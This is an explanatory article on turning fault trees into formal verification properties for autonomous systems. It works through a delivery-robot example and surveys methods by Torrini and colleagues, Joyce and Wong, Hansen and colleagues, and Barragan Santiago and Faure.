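# Deriving formal verification properties for autonomous systems from fault trees

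## Fault trees, formal properties and a small example

Fault tree analysis is a method for working out how an accident could happen. An analyst starts from one unwanted event, such as a robot striking a person, and works backwards through its causes until none needs further breakdown. The result is a diagram called a fault tree, whose logic gates show how the causes combine. Formal verification uses mathematical techniques to decide whether a system, or a model of it, satisfies a precisely stated property. Deriving verification properties from a fault tree means rewriting its logic as formulas that a verification tool can test.

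Fault trees can help fill a gap in formal verification. A verification tool can determine whether a system satisfies a formula, but it doesn't help with choosing the formula. A robot may satisfy a hundred well-formed properties while the list omits the one that would have prevented an accident. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, counts "what properties to check the system for" among the matters that need careful thought, and compares the skill involved to that of writing good tests. A fault tree can guide this choice because it records which combinations of events an analyst has identified as leading to harm, but it cannot show whether a particular system ever reaches one of them.

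### Origins

The technique began at Bell Laboratories with work on the Minuteman, an American nuclear missile. Ericson (1999) credits H. Watson, working with A. Mearns, and dates the start to 1961; Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a guide for aircraft engineers, gives 1962. Bell had to determine how well the missile's launch control system guarded against an accidental launch, and which component failures would most increase that risk. The Bell report is dated 15 September 1962, and its chapter on method survives as a reprint in Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*.

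That chapter explains the idea with a household hot-water tank. The tank bursts if its relief valve fails to act while heat keeps reaching the water. Heat keeps reaching the water if the temperature sensor fails to trigger the controller, the controller fails to operate the gas valve, or the gas valve fails to close. The Bell engineers wrote this as an equation in Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false, with multiplication for "and" and addition for "or". They also pointed out that the equation assumes nothing else lets water out of the tank, since an open tap would prevent the burst.

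Other industries took the method up. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) set out its rules for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) revised them for NASA. *BFL* (Nicoletti, Hahn and Stoelinga, 2022) lists the US aviation and nuclear regulators and the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 among those that require fault trees. *Fault Tree Analysis* (Ruijters and Stoelinga) describes a looser aviation rule. A 1998 policy requires formal risk management for high-consequence decisions, and the regulator's handbook lists fault trees as one of the tools. Either way, many makers of safety-critical systems already have fault trees, which is part of the appeal of reusing them.

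### Events and gates

The event at the root of the tree is called the top event. The leaves are basic events, which are causes the analyst does not break down further, and the events in between are intermediate events. A basic event can be a hardware failure, a human error or a software error.

Gates link each event to its causes. The output event of an AND gate, written ∧, occurs if all of its input events occur. The output event of an OR gate, written ∨, occurs if at least one of its input events occurs. Under the rule in Boeing's guide for aircraft engineers, an engineer uses an OR gate if an event will by itself cause the next higher event. Otherwise, the engineer works out what is necessary and sufficient for the higher event and uses an AND gate. Some trees also contain gates that specify the order or timing of their inputs.

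Ruijters and Stoelinga define exactly what a fault tree means. For any set of basic events, those in the set are treated as having occurred, and so as true, and the rest as false. An AND gate is true if all its inputs are true, and an OR gate is true if at least one is. Working upwards from the leaves gives true or false for the top event. If the top event is true, the set is a cut set, and it is minimal if no smaller set inside it is also a cut set. In a tree built only from AND and OR gates, further failures never make a true top event false, so the minimal cut sets together describe every way the tree allows the accident.

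This definition specifies what a tree means but does not establish that the tree describes the machine accurately. Its gates may be incorrect, meaning that the listed causes do not always suffice for the output, or incomplete, meaning that the output can occur without them. Vesely and colleagues warn that a fault tree covers only the causes the analyst finds credible.

### The delivery robot

Consider a delivery robot moving along a corridor that people also use. The top event is H, "the robot strikes a person", and there are five basic events:

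- P: a person is in the robot's path.
- B: the brakes have failed.
- M: the detector misses the person.
- O: the obstacle flag, the detector's signal that something is ahead, is set.
- V: the drive command is on.

The tree combines them as follows:

H = P ∧ (B ∨ M ∨ (O ∧ V))

The robot strikes a person if someone is in its path and it does not stop. It may fail to stop because the brakes have failed, because the detector has missed the person, or because the control software keeps the drive command on even though the detector has raised the flag. The fault tree is close in shape to the one for the 1962 water tank, with one more gate at the bottom.

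Only B and M are failures of a part. The other events are expected in normal operation, since people walk in corridors, the flag goes up whenever the detector notices something, and the drive command is on during every delivery. Vesely and colleagues mark normally expected events with a house symbol, and they distinguish faults from failures. A drawbridge that rises on an attendant's mistimed command has not failed, because it followed the command, but its rising is still a fault. Similarly, the combination O ∧ V is a fault that can occur even when the brakes, motor and detector are all working.

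Their handbook also contains a check that reveals an assumption in the robot's tree. The inputs of an OR gate should restate its output in more specific terms. If they cause the output instead, an AND gate is probably missing. Failed brakes cause a robot to run on only if it is already moving. The tree omits this condition because the example assumes the robot is moving, much as the Bell engineers assumed the tap was closed.

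The letters stand for conditions that hold at the same moment, even if they began at different times. For example, the robot's brakes may fail an hour before anyone steps in front of it. The launch study that Boeing reprinted likewise states that the malfunctions behind an accidental launch have to coexist but need not occur simultaneously.

To find the minimal cut sets, give the intermediate events names and substitute from the top down. Let S be "the robot does not stop" and K "the robot drives on although the flag is set". The tree then consists of three equations:

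H = P ∧ S  
S = B ∨ M ∨ K  
K = O ∧ V

Putting the second equation into the first gives

H = P ∧ (B ∨ M ∨ K)

P can now move inside the bracket, just as one multiplies out a bracket in ordinary algebra:

H = (P ∧ B) ∨ (P ∧ M) ∨ (P ∧ K)

Replacing K by its own causes leaves only basic events:

H = (P ∧ B) ∨ (P ∧ M) ∨ (P ∧ O ∧ V)

Each bracket is a cut set, which yields {P, B}, {P, M} and {P, O, V}. All three are minimal because removing any event from one of them makes H false. Removing P leaves the path clear, and removing any other event lets the robot stop. The set {P, B, V} is also a cut set, but it is not minimal because it contains {P, B}. The five events allow 32 combinations of true and false. H is true in 13 of them, and each of these contains at least one minimal cut set. Ruijters and Stoelinga apply the same top-down method to the tree of a computer system, where the condition "system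 in use" takes the place of P.

A tree can also be turned around. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe the success tree, the logical opposite of a fault tree, which gives conditions that guarantee the absence of the top event. With ¬ for "not", the robot's success tree is

¬H = ¬P ∨ (¬B ∧ ¬M ∧ (¬O ∨ ¬V))

No collision occurs if the path is clear, or if the brakes work, the detector does not miss the person, and the flag and the drive command are not on at the same time. This is nearly a specification, but it describes a single moment, and a robot has to stay safe for as long as it runs.

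### Temporal logic

Temporal logic adds time to formulas of this kind. Its two common forms are linear temporal logic (LTL) and computation tree logic (CTL). LTL describes single runs, where a run is the sequence of states that a system passes through. A system satisfies an LTL formula if all its runs do. CTL describes the branching futures open from a given state. Its operators begin with A, for "on all runs from here", or E, for "on at least one run from here".

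| Operator | Meaning | Example for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| G φ (always) | φ holds at every moment of the run | G ¬H: the robot never strikes a person. |
| F φ (eventually) | φ holds now or at some later moment | F ¬V: sooner or later the drive command goes off. |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ holds at some point, and φ holds at every moment before it | ¬V U ¬O: the drive command stays off until the flag clears, and the flag does clear. |
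| φ W ψ (weak until) | like U, but ψ may never come, in which case φ holds for ever | ¬V W ¬O: the drive command stays off until the flag clears, even if it never does. |
| AG φ | φ holds in every state that the system can reach | AG ¬H: no reachable state is a collision. |
| AF φ | every run reaches a state where φ holds | AF ¬V: whatever happens, the drive command goes off at some point. |
| EF φ | at least one run reaches a state where φ holds | EF H: there is some way for a collision to come about. |

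The choice between U and W is easy to get wrong. Suppose the robot halts in front of a wall that someone has built across its route. The flag never clears, so ¬V U ¬O is false, even though the robot has behaved correctly. ¬V W ¬O is true because W, unlike U, does not require the flag to clear eventually.

For plain safety requirements, the two logics often agree. A system satisfies G ¬H exactly when AG ¬H holds in its starting state, and both are equivalent to ¬EF H. The logics differ on requirements about what must remain possible. For example, AG EF ¬V means that from every state the robot can reach, some continuation switches the drive off. LTL cannot express this, because the robot may never take that continuation.

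### Model checking and runtime monitoring

A model checker is a program that takes a formula and a model of a system, usually a finite-state machine, and searches every reachable state for a violation of the formula. If it finds one, it can normally print the run that leads there. In the robot example, a person might step out and the flag go up, but the drive command stay on for one more control cycle, causing a collision. The search is automatic and exhaustive, but the number of states can grow too large. The five basic events allow at most 32 states, but adding a position on a grid of 100 by 100 cells and ten possible speeds raises that limit to 3.2 million. Theorem provers, which construct a proof instead of searching, can handle infinitely many states but require more expertise.

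Luckcuck describes how Webster and colleagues used a model checker on the decision-making program of a pilotless aircraft, taking their properties from the Rules of the Air that the UK Civil Aviation Authority sets for human pilots. Few autonomous machines have an existing set of rules like this. For a robot that shares a corridor with hospital visitors, somebody has to work out what the rules should be, and a fault tree is one systematic way to do that.

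A runtime monitor checks the system itself by comparing events with a formula, either as they happen or afterwards from a log. The robot's monitor could read the obstacle flag and the drive command and cut the power as soon as both are on. A monitor needs no complete model of the surroundings, so it is useful where the real corridor differs from the designer's model of it. However, it uses some memory and processor time, and it can check only the run so far. It can therefore report a breach of G ¬H at the instant of a collision, but never a breach of F ¬V, because the drive command might still switch off later, however long the robot has been driving.

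Formal methods research on autonomous robots mostly uses model checking. In *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 181 papers from 2007 to 2024 and found model checking in 130, runtime verification in 24 and theorem proving in 18. Temporal logic was the most common language for specifying properties, used in 90 papers, and another 21 used probabilistic versions of it. The search terms named the three verification approaches and may have favoured them, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

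### What autonomy changes

The early fault trees dealt mostly with hardware, and Boeing's ground rules for the missile analysis assumed that failures occur at random. That assumption suits B well enough, because brakes wear out and a maintenance record gives some idea how often.

V is different because software decides when an autonomous robot drives, taking the place of the attendant at the drawbridge. If the program keeps the drive command on after the flag goes up, no part has broken, and the same inputs may well produce the same decision next time, so a failure rate describes this problem poorly. However, Luckcuck points out that engineers can inspect and verify a program's decisions if it works by explicit rules, which is almost impossible with a human operator.

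P is difficult because the designers only partly know the surroundings, where people step out of doorways and furniture moves. Luckcuck calls the difference between a design-time model and the world the reality gap, and regards the operating environment as arguably the biggest external challenge in verifying such systems. Rough models can still be useful despite this gap. In one study that Luckcuck cites, a low-fidelity simulation reproduced all but one of 33 bugs from a robot's field test. However, those bugs were already known from the field test, so the result is weaker evidence about situations that nobody has yet met.

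Finally, M may depend on a component whose behaviour is learned through training rather than set by written rules. Verification research has been slow to address such components. Azaiez and colleagues found that only 31 of the 181 papers they examined applied formal methods to them, though the number has been rising since 2018. In the robot's tree, M is a basic event with nothing beneath it. If the detector is a neural network, its designers have no written rules from which to predict when it will miss a person.

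## Turning AND and OR gates into safety conditions

The robot's success tree gives the circumstances in which no collision can occur at a given moment. Before a model checker can use it, an engineer must determine whether that conclusion follows from the gates and which parts of the formula the robot's software can affect. Torrini, Caspi and Raymond worked through both questions for a Paris railway in *From Fault-Trees to Safety Conditions* (2007).

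Their project, PROOFER, brought together RATP, which runs the Paris underground, the system supplier Alcatel (now Thales), the verification company Prover Technology and the research laboratory Verimag. The partners wanted to prove the safety of an interlocking, a program that observes trains and controls signals, track switches and crossing barriers to prevent collisions and derailments. A model checker could search a model of train movements and switch responses for derailments, but such a model can be too large for the available tools to handle with reasonable resources. Prover Technology therefore divided the work so that railway experts first wrote conditions on variables that the control program can read or set, and a model checker then tested the program against those conditions alone. Torrini and colleagues wanted to derive the conditions from fault trees because these are popular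 in the railway industry, whose specialists would supervise the modelling.

### Each gate as two implications

Fault tree theory usually treats a gate as an equation that defines an event in terms of its inputs. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) takes this view and illustrates it with a canal lock in Utrecht that has a "fish doorbell", which members of the public ring when an underwater camera shows fish waiting. In the paper's tree, the lock fails to open if the electricity fails, or if both the public and the lock operator fail to act. This is true by definition within the tree, but it can be wrong about the real lock, because a broken hinge might also keep it shut.

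Torrini and colleagues split the equation into two claims that can be right or wrong separately. With ⇒ for "if ... then", completeness runs from the output to its causes, and correctness runs from the causes to the output. The robot's three gates give six implications:

| Gate | Completeness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| H = P ∧ S | H ⇒ P ∧ S | P ∧ S ⇒ H |
| S = B ∨ M ∨ K | S ⇒ B ∨ M ∨ K | B ∨ M ∨ K ⇒ S |
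| K = O ∧ V | K ⇒ O ∧ V | O ∧ V ⇒ K |

In the middle row, completeness means that if the robot does not stop, then its brakes have failed, its detector has missed the person, or it is driving on despite the flag. Correctness means that any one of these is enough to keep the robot from stopping.

### From the root to a safety condition

The derivation starts at the root and uses only the completeness column, replacing each event with what it implies:

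H ⇒ P ∧ S  
⇒ P ∧ (B ∨ M ∨ K)  
⇒ P ∧ (B ∨ M ∨ (O ∧ V))

These replacements are valid because the formulas contain no "not". If one part of an AND/OR formula gives way to something that follows from it, the new formula follows from the old one. The process must also end, since each event has its own name and no event is its own cause. Multiplying out the last line gives the cut-set formula, here called C:

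C = (P ∧ B) ∨ (P ∧ M) ∨ (P ∧ O ∧ V)

(Torrini and colleagues call it M, but the robot's tree already uses that letter for a missed detection.)

This is the same formula as before, but it now rests on weaker assumptions. Complete gates alone give H ⇒ C, so every collision involves at least one of the three combinations. Turned round, this becomes ¬C ⇒ ¬H: if none of the combinations occurs, there is no collision. ¬C is therefore a safety condition. If the completeness implications hold at every moment of a run, the conclusion does too, and G ¬C guarantees G ¬H. Ruling out an OR means ruling out each of its parts, so G ¬C splits into three formulas that engineers can check separately:

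G ¬(P ∧ B)  
G ¬(P ∧ M)  
G ¬(P ∧ O ∧ V)

These safety conditions assume that a gate's inputs and output hold at the same time. Gates that specify an order or a delay need different formulas.

### Why no weaker condition will do

Safety alone is easy to achieve. For example, closing the corridor to people makes P false forever and prevents every collision. A useful condition should forbid as little as possible, which is why correctness matters.

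If the gates are correct, O and V together give K, K gives S, and S together with P gives H. The same reasoning covers the other two combinations, so C ⇒ H, or equivalently ¬H ⇒ ¬C. Any condition D that prevents the collision satisfies D ⇒ ¬H, and therefore D ⇒ ¬C. D is thus at least as strict as ¬C, which makes ¬C the weakest safety condition that the tree supports. Closing the corridor rules out 16 of the 32 combinations of basic events, whereas ¬C rules out only the 13 in which the robot strikes someone.

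Mistakes in the two columns therefore have different consequences. Suppose the robot is parked in front of a visitor with failed brakes. P ∧ B is true but nobody is hurt, so the gates are incorrect. ¬C is still safe, but stricter than necessary. Now suppose a porter's trolley pushes the robot into somebody while the robot's brakes, detector and software are all working. The tree has no branch for this, so its gates are incomplete, and a collision occurs even though ¬C holds. An engineer could prove ¬C correctly and still miss this accident. Torrini and colleagues accordingly treat completeness as what ultimately matters for safety, and correctness as what keeps the conditions from being too strict.

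Gates are often not strictly correct. *Causality and Temporal Dependencies in the Design of Fault Management Systems* (2017) uses model-based safety analysis, in which software searches a system model for combinations of faults that can lead to the accident. It treats such a combination, or cut set, as a condition that may cause the top event but is not sufficient for it. The same combination may lead to the accident in some runs and not in others. Forbidding it altogether is cautious, but the weakest-condition result no longer applies.

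The derivation assumes that the fault tree is complete and does nothing to establish it. Selvaraj, Fei and Fabian (2020), in *Supervisory Control Theory in System Safety Analysis*, translate fault trees into state machines, motivated by automated driving, and also leave exhaustiveness to the analyst. For a pressure tank's fault tree, their tool confirmed that the failure of one particular relay is enough to rupture the tank, while a failed pressure switch is enough only if the timer relay also fails. These results show that the tree has the intended logic, but checking whether the tank could rupture in some other way requires a model of the tank.

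### What the controller can see and change

The formula ¬C mentions people, brakes and missed detections, but a control program can act only on its own variables. Torrini and colleagues therefore borrow from the control theory of discrete event systems, which Ramadge and Wonham surveyed in *The control of discrete event systems* (1989), and distinguish events, which happen at an instant, from conditions, which last. An event is controllable if the program can allow or prevent it, as with a command to a track switch, and uncontrollable if the environment determines whether it happens. A condition is observable if the program can tell whether it holds. If a condition is unobservable, they assume the program can never tell that it is false, even where someone could in theory infer this from other signals.

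The aim is to derive rules of the form "do not perform this controllable action while these observable conditions hold." Torrini and colleagues use the term "dead ends" for branches of the tree that cannot contribute to such a rule, either because the condition at the head of the branch is unobservable or because the branch contains no controllable event.

When a dead end is only part of a combination, the algorithm treats it as always true, which is the worst case, and deletes it from the combination. This is safe because a shorter combination is easier to fulfil, so forbidding it rules out more behaviour, including some that is harmless. If the whole combination is a dead end, nothing is left to forbid. No controller can then prevent that route to the accident, and Torrini and colleagues describe the system as inherently unsafe.

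Their method also differs from ordinary cut-set analysis in how it treats intermediate events. A minimal cut set lists only the leaves, but an accident may develop in stages, and the controller may have to withhold an action partway through. The algorithm therefore traces the accident backwards one stage at a time. It keeps any combination that contains only conditions and controllable events, and at least one controllable event.

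### A derailment in disguise

The paper's worked example comes from a train derailment, but Thales asked the researchers to disguise it, so the published accident is a cat eating a bird. This happens if the cat is in the room while the bird is free. The bird gets free when someone opens its cage, and the cat gets in if the room door is open and the cat is behind it. The controller can decide whether to open the cage or the door, but it cannot observe whether the cat is behind the door.

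The algorithm starts from "the cat eats the bird" and replaces it with its immediate causes, the cat being in the room and the bird becoming free. Replacing the second cause with opening the cage gives a combination worth keeping, because it joins an observable condition to a controllable action. Tracing the cat's side instead leads to the cat's entry, then to the open door and the cat behind it. The algorithm deletes the cat behind the door as unobservable and carries on to the act of opening the door. It generates nine combinations in all and discards five, leaving four rules:

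- Do not open the cage while the cat is in the room.
- Do not open the cage while the room door is open.
- Do not open the room door while the bird is free.
- Do not open the cage and the room door at the same time.

The tree has only one minimal cut set: opening the door, the cat being behind it, and opening the cage. If these are read as simultaneous events, the cut set yields only the last rule, and somebody could still open the cage an hour after the cat had walked in. The other three rules come from the intermediate stages. The second and third are stricter than a well-informed observer would need, since they apply even if the cat is asleep in another building.

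The number of minimal cut sets can grow exponentially with the number of OR gates, and when the analysis considers every stage, AND gates can cause exponential growth too. If an accident needs ten separate processes, each at one of two stages, the stages can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. Torrini and colleagues built a program, VeriFT, that carries out the extraction, but they give no results for the Paris interlocking. The example shows that the algorithm works on a small tree, but not how many rules a full railway junction would produce.

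### The delivery robot's three branches

Applied to the robot, the same distinctions treat the three minimal cut sets very differently.

The set {P, O, V} contains something the controller controls, because the program decides whether the drive command is on. It can also read the obstacle flag. It cannot observe P, since the flag goes up for a wall or a cardboard box as well as for a person. Deleting P leaves O ∧ V, and the derived property is

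G ¬(O ∧ V)

The robot must never have the drive command on while the flag is set. A model checker can test this property against the control program without a model of how people move, and a runtime monitor can check it because both values are inside the robot. The property is stronger than the original G ¬(P ∧ O ∧ V) because it rules out 8 of the 32 combinations of basic events instead of 4. In the four additional combinations, the flag is set and the robot is driving but nobody is in the way, so the robot will sometimes stop for a box it could have pushed aside.

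If the flag goes up while the robot is already driving, the program has to switch the drive off. Torrini and colleagues derive only rules that forbid actions, and they list required actions as future work. A prohibition is enough if the program renews the drive command in every control cycle, because the program can stop renewing it. If the command stays on until something cancels it, the engineer has to add a rule by hand that requires the program to cancel it. Their analysis of stages also assumes that a condition never becomes false once it is true, which doesn't fit a flag that goes up and down repeatedly.

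{P, B} contains no controllable event. The program cannot keep people out of the corridor or stop the brakes from wearing out, so the result is a target for the hardware. Suppose the designers accept that a person may be in the path of a robot with failed brakes for at most one ten-millionth of its operating time, and that people are in its path 1% of the time. If the two events are independent, the brakes may be failed for at most 1/100,000 of the operating time. Torrini and colleagues proposed something similar with "rare events", which would give a weaker form of safety that holds in most cases.

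How much ends up in this category depends on how the analyst drew the tree. The robot's tree omits the condition that failed brakes matter only when the robot is moving. With that condition added, the combination would include the drive command. If the robot could test its own brakes, the controller would gain a rule against setting off while the test indicates a fault. The hardware target would still have to cover brake failures during a journey.

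The combination {P, M} yields no safety condition for the controller. The program cannot observe or control either P or M. It cannot observe M because the detector cannot report a person it missed. If the algorithm deletes both, it is left with an empty combination, which counts as always true. The corresponding rule is that "true" must never hold, which no program can satisfy. If the detector is a neural network, this branch also has no obvious failure rate to use instead, unlike {P, B}.

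Strictly speaking, then, the method classes the delivery robot as inherently unsafe, as it would any vehicle whose brakes can fail in front of a person. A more useful way to state the result is as a conditional guarantee:

G ¬(O ∧ V) ∧ G ¬(P ∧ B) ∧ G ¬(P ∧ M) ⇒ G ¬H

The software team can prove the first part. The other two are assumptions, and other people have to supply the evidence for them.

### Safety verification conditions

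Nine years earlier, Joyce and Wong (1998) took a less mechanical approach in *Generating Safety Verification Conditions Through Fault Tree Analysis and Rigorous Reasoning*. They consider an imaginary chemical factory where sensors send reactor vessel temperatures to a system that displays them to operators. The hazard is that the system displays an invalid temperature. A displayed value is invalid if the vessel's actual temperature was never within a set tolerance of it during the last L milliseconds. Displaying "unavailable" counts as safe because it doesn't mislead anyone.

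Joyce and Wong argue by contradiction. They suppose that the hazard has occurred and trace it backwards, as in a fault tree. Whenever the argument needs a fact in order to continue, they write that fact down as a "safety verification condition". If they reach a contradiction, the hazard cannot occur as long as all the conditions hold. The factory needs five of them:

1. The value on the screen is the one that the software most recently set.
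2. Whenever the software sets a value, it received that value from the sensors at most p milliseconds earlier.
3. Whenever the software receives a value, the vessel's actual temperature was within tolerance of it at most d milliseconds earlier.
4. L > d + w, where w is how long the system keeps showing a value without an update.
5. If more than w milliseconds have passed since the last update, the display has changed to "unavailable" or to another value, and it did so more than p milliseconds after that update.

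The first three conditions rule out corrupted values, so an invalid temperature on the screen can only be an old one that matched the vessel more than L milliseconds ago. Since it took at most d milliseconds to arrive, the system received it more than L − d milliseconds ago, which is longer than w by the fourth condition. By the fifth, the display has changed since then, which contradicts the assumption that the old value is still on the screen. For example, if values go stale after five seconds and the sensors can take up to one second to report, the system must stop displaying a value under four seconds after receiving it.

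Wong (1998), in *Safety Verification Conditions for Software-Intensive Critical Systems*, also drew an ordinary fault tree for this hazard and negated its six basic events. One resulting condition was that the system should mark a temperature as unavailable before it becomes stale. This is correct but too vague to test because it doesn't relate the sensor delay to the timeout. It also doesn't indicate the need for the minimum delay in the fifth condition. Without that delay, the system could receive a last update, blank the screen before showing it, and then display the update indefinitely.

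In *Refinement of Safety-Related Hazards into Verifiable Code Assertions*, Wong and Joyce turn the conditions into assertions about source code. They first divide each condition among the software blocks that handle the data, separating what a block must compute from how fast it must do so. They then restate it in terms of the actual messages and data fields. For the block that reads sensor messages and passes them on, the second condition requires every temperature in an outgoing message to have a matching entry in the incoming one. This goes from output to input, but tools for checking code usually work from input to output, so Wong and Joyce use the contrapositive. If a temperature has no match in the incoming message, it must not appear in the outgoing one. They write this as an annotation for SPARK Examiner, a tool that helps verify programs written in a restricted form of Ada.

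The method is based on ordinary fault tree analysis, but it argues by contradiction, as software fault tree analysis does. Software fault tree analysis starts from a hazardous output and works back through the program line by line until it reaches a contradiction or a way for the hazard to happen. NASA's software engineering handbook reports two applications of it. One covered about 6,000 lines of shutdown software for a Canadian nuclear power plant and found no errors, though the engineers added runtime checks as a result. It took three months of work, compared with 30 years for full functional verification. That difference is less dramatic than it looks, because the fault trees dealt only with hazards and the full verification covered everything the software did. NASA also cautions that these figures probably don't scale up to larger programs. The other application covered about 1,200 lines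 of extensively tested code for the spacecraft FIREWHEEL and revealed an unanticipated environmental hazard that could have destroyed the craft.

### What each method leaves to judgement

In the French method, experts make nearly all the judgements before the derivation. They draw the fault tree, vouch for the completeness of its gates, and label each event or condition by what the controller can observe and change. A program then derives the rules, so the main concern is errors in the input. If the experts omit a cause, the corresponding rule will be missing, and if they wrongly label a condition as observable, the program will produce a rule that the controller cannot follow.

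Joyce and Wong's method requires judgement at every step. They concede that "some inspiration is required" to formulate each condition, and argue that many small inspirations are better than a few big ones. They made a mistake in an earlier version of the fifth condition, which allowed a stale temperature to stay on the screen if the system received updates but failed to display them, and three external reviewers missed it. Wong later wrote the whole argument as a single formula, in which the conditions and definitions together imply that the hazard does not occur. Wong proposed checking the formula with the theorem prover HOL but had not yet done so. A machine check would have been worthwhile, because Wong's formal version of the fifth condition allows the display to change exactly p milliseconds after the update, while the English version and the final step of the argument require it to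 change later than that.

The Canadian method takes more effort, but it can express conditions that the French one cannot. The fifth condition requires the system to act, whereas Torrini and colleagues can only forbid actions. The first and third conditions concern the display hardware and the sensors, which lie outside the software under analysis. Writing them down turns unstated assumptions into explicit claims that somebody has to justify. Applied to the robot's {P, M} branch, the method would yield the condition that whenever a person is in the robot's path, the detector raises the flag within a stated time. The control program cannot ensure this, so the evidence would have to come from the detector.

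## Adding order and time to the derived properties

The property G ¬(O ∧ V) forbids any overlap between the obstacle flag and the drive command, however short and whichever came first. No moving robot can satisfy it, because some time always passes between the flag going up and the program switching the drive off. A usable property has to distinguish a robot that sets off towards an obstacle from one that is already moving when the obstacle appears, and it has to set a deadline for the second robot to switch off its drive. Several researchers have extended the translation from fault trees to formulas to cover order and time, but the resulting formulas are easier to get wrong than the Boolean ones.

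### Passing a prohibition down the tree

In *From safety analysis to software requirements*, Hansen, Ravn and Stavridou (1998) propose that safety analysts and programmers share one model of the system, whose state changes over time. They interpret the events and gates of a fault tree as formulas about that model, and derive requirements for software components from these formulas. The formulas are written in the duration calculus, a logic that describes intervals instead of single moments. It can express events that last for some time, such as a power failure of more than ten seconds. A formula can also split a run of the system into two parts and describe each part differently.

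The derivation begins by forbidding the top event. At an OR gate, the prohibition passes to every input, since any one of them would produce the output. An AND gate leaves a choice, because its output cannot occur as long as one input is missing. Walker (2009), in *Pandora*, a thesis on fault trees that involve time, gives the resulting requirement for inputs X and Y as ¬X ∨ ¬Y. Designers can make this choice once for the whole run or afresh at every moment:

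G ¬X ∨ G ¬Y  
G (¬X ∨ ¬Y)

The first formula requires that one of the inputs never holds. Applied to O and V, it describes a robot whose flag never goes up or one that never drives. The second formula, which is the property derived earlier, requires only that the two inputs never hold at the same time.

Reif, Schellhorn and Thums (2001), in *Integration formaler Spezifikation und Sicherheitsanalyse*, found this problem in a level crossing that trains control by radio. The danger is that the barriers are open while a train has permission to cross. Neither condition is a fault by itself. They therefore argue that splitting the two at an AND gate makes sense only if the engineers intend to exclude one of them altogether, by keeping the barriers permanently shut or never letting a train through. They also object that one entry in the example tree of Hansen and colleagues, an observation interval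 of less than 30 seconds, is not a fault.

Engineers save work when they can exclude an event altogether. Reif and colleagues proved that preventing one basic event in each minimal cut set is enough to prevent the top event, even if causes come before their effects, provided that every gate passes a completeness check in the duration calculus. Closing the robot's corridor prevents a basic event in each of the three sets.

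Hansen and colleagues also had to decide what an AND gate means when events take time. Xiang (2005), in *Fault Tree Analysis and Formal Methods for Requirements Engineering*, reports that they considered a gate whose inputs could occur at different times, but rejected it because an input would count forever once it had occurred. If the robot's brakes failed last year and a person steps into its path today, both causes would count as present, even if a mechanic had repaired the brakes in between. They instead required the inputs to hold at the same time. They also ignored any delay between the causes and the accident. A quick operator might prevent the accident during that delay, but in their view the design of a safety-critical system should not rely on quick reactions or luck.

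Their requirements are either safety commitments, which concern the design, or safety assumptions, which concern physical failures and human errors. This division is much like the one in the robot's conditional guarantee. In *Linking Safety Analysis to Safety Requirements*, Hansen (1996) had already applied the approach to railway interlocking and used it with event trees and cause-consequence diagrams as well as fault trees.

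Gorski and Wardzinski (1996), in *Deriving real-time requirements for software from safety analysis*, keep the ordinary gates and add an enabling condition, which specifies how the events must relate in time before they cause harm. Walker illustrates this with a gas explosion, which needs a leak and a flame to overlap for longer than some time t. Engineers can then prevent the enabling condition without ruling out either event, for example by requiring that no leak lasts longer than t. If t is 20 seconds and the shut-off valve takes 5 seconds to close, the software has 15 seconds to detect the leak and send the command.

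If somebody strikes a match an hour into a leak, the match and the leak overlap for only a second or two, so the formula would not count this as an explosion. A limit on the overlap alone would therefore miss the match, which the limit on the length of the leak covers. Walker raises a more general drawback of this approach. Because the timing is part of the event descriptions, the usual reduction to minimal cut sets cannot use it, for instance to discard a combination whose timing is impossible.

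### A station that tests gear wheels

*From Fault Tree Analysis to Model Checking of Logic Controllers* (Barragan Santiago and Faure, 2005) describes a method intended for automation engineers who use fault trees but have never seen temporal logic. It provides a template for each type of gate, so the engineer only fills in the controller's variables.

Their example is one station of a Bosch system that assembles and disassembles gear wheels. A carriage receives a wheel and moves right, passing under a sensor that detects whether it is carrying anything. It stops at a testing position, where a pneumatic cylinder probes the bore of the wheel to find out whether a bearing is in place. The carriage then continues to a transfer position, where a gripper takes the wheel, and returns for the next one. Five signals matter here:

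- pd: the sensor detects a part on the carriage.
- tp: the carriage is at the testing position.
- trp: the carriage is at the transfer position.
- V+: the command to extend the cylinder is on.
- M−: the command to move the carriage left is on.

For AND and OR gates, which they call static, the template is AG ¬(...), with the gate's Boolean expression in the brackets. One fault in their tree is that the controller extends the cylinder while the carriage is somewhere else. This gives

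AG ¬(V+ ∧ ¬tp)

It has the same form as the robot's G ¬(O ∧ V), and a model checker can test it against the control program alone.

That is possible because the tree must be drawn so that controller faults join physical faults only through OR gates. The controller's part of the prohibition can then go to the model checker and the physical part to somebody else. Suppose the station had a mechanical guard that blocked the cylinder away from the testing position. Damage would then require both a wrong command and a broken guard, joined by an AND gate. The property would become AG ¬(V+ ∧ ¬tp ∧ "guard broken"), but a model of the controller has no variable for the guard. Under the rule, the analyst has to ignore the guard and treat the wrong command as sufficient by itself. Torrini and colleagues deleted unobservable conditions out of the same caution. The robot's tree breaks the rule because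 P and O ∧ V meet at an AND gate, so P had to be removed before the formula was usable.

The separation also depends on the sensors. The signal tp comes from a switch, and if the switch sticks in the "on" position, the controller can extend the cylinder anywhere without violating the formula. The published tree has no branch for this failure because it lists physical failures only as reasons why the cylinder fails to extend. The guarantee that Barragan Santiago and Faure state still holds, because it assumes that no physical failure occurs.

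### Faults that depend on order

Walker and Papadopoulos (2007), in *Qualitative Temporal Analysis*, show what an ordinary fault tree misses when the order of failures matters. Their system has a main unit A and two standby units, B and C. One sensor starts B when A's output stops, and a second sensor starts C when B's output stops. The ordinary tree has a minimal cut set in which A and the first sensor fail. That combination is harmless if the sensor fails last, because B is already running by then, so forbidding it in every order is stricter than necessary.

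Another cut set consists of A, B and C, which suggests that the system survives as long as one unit works. However, if B fails while idle and A fails afterwards, B never produces any output, so the second sensor cannot detect that output stopping. C therefore never starts, and the system fails even though C still works. The tree has no cut set for this case, so its gates are incomplete.

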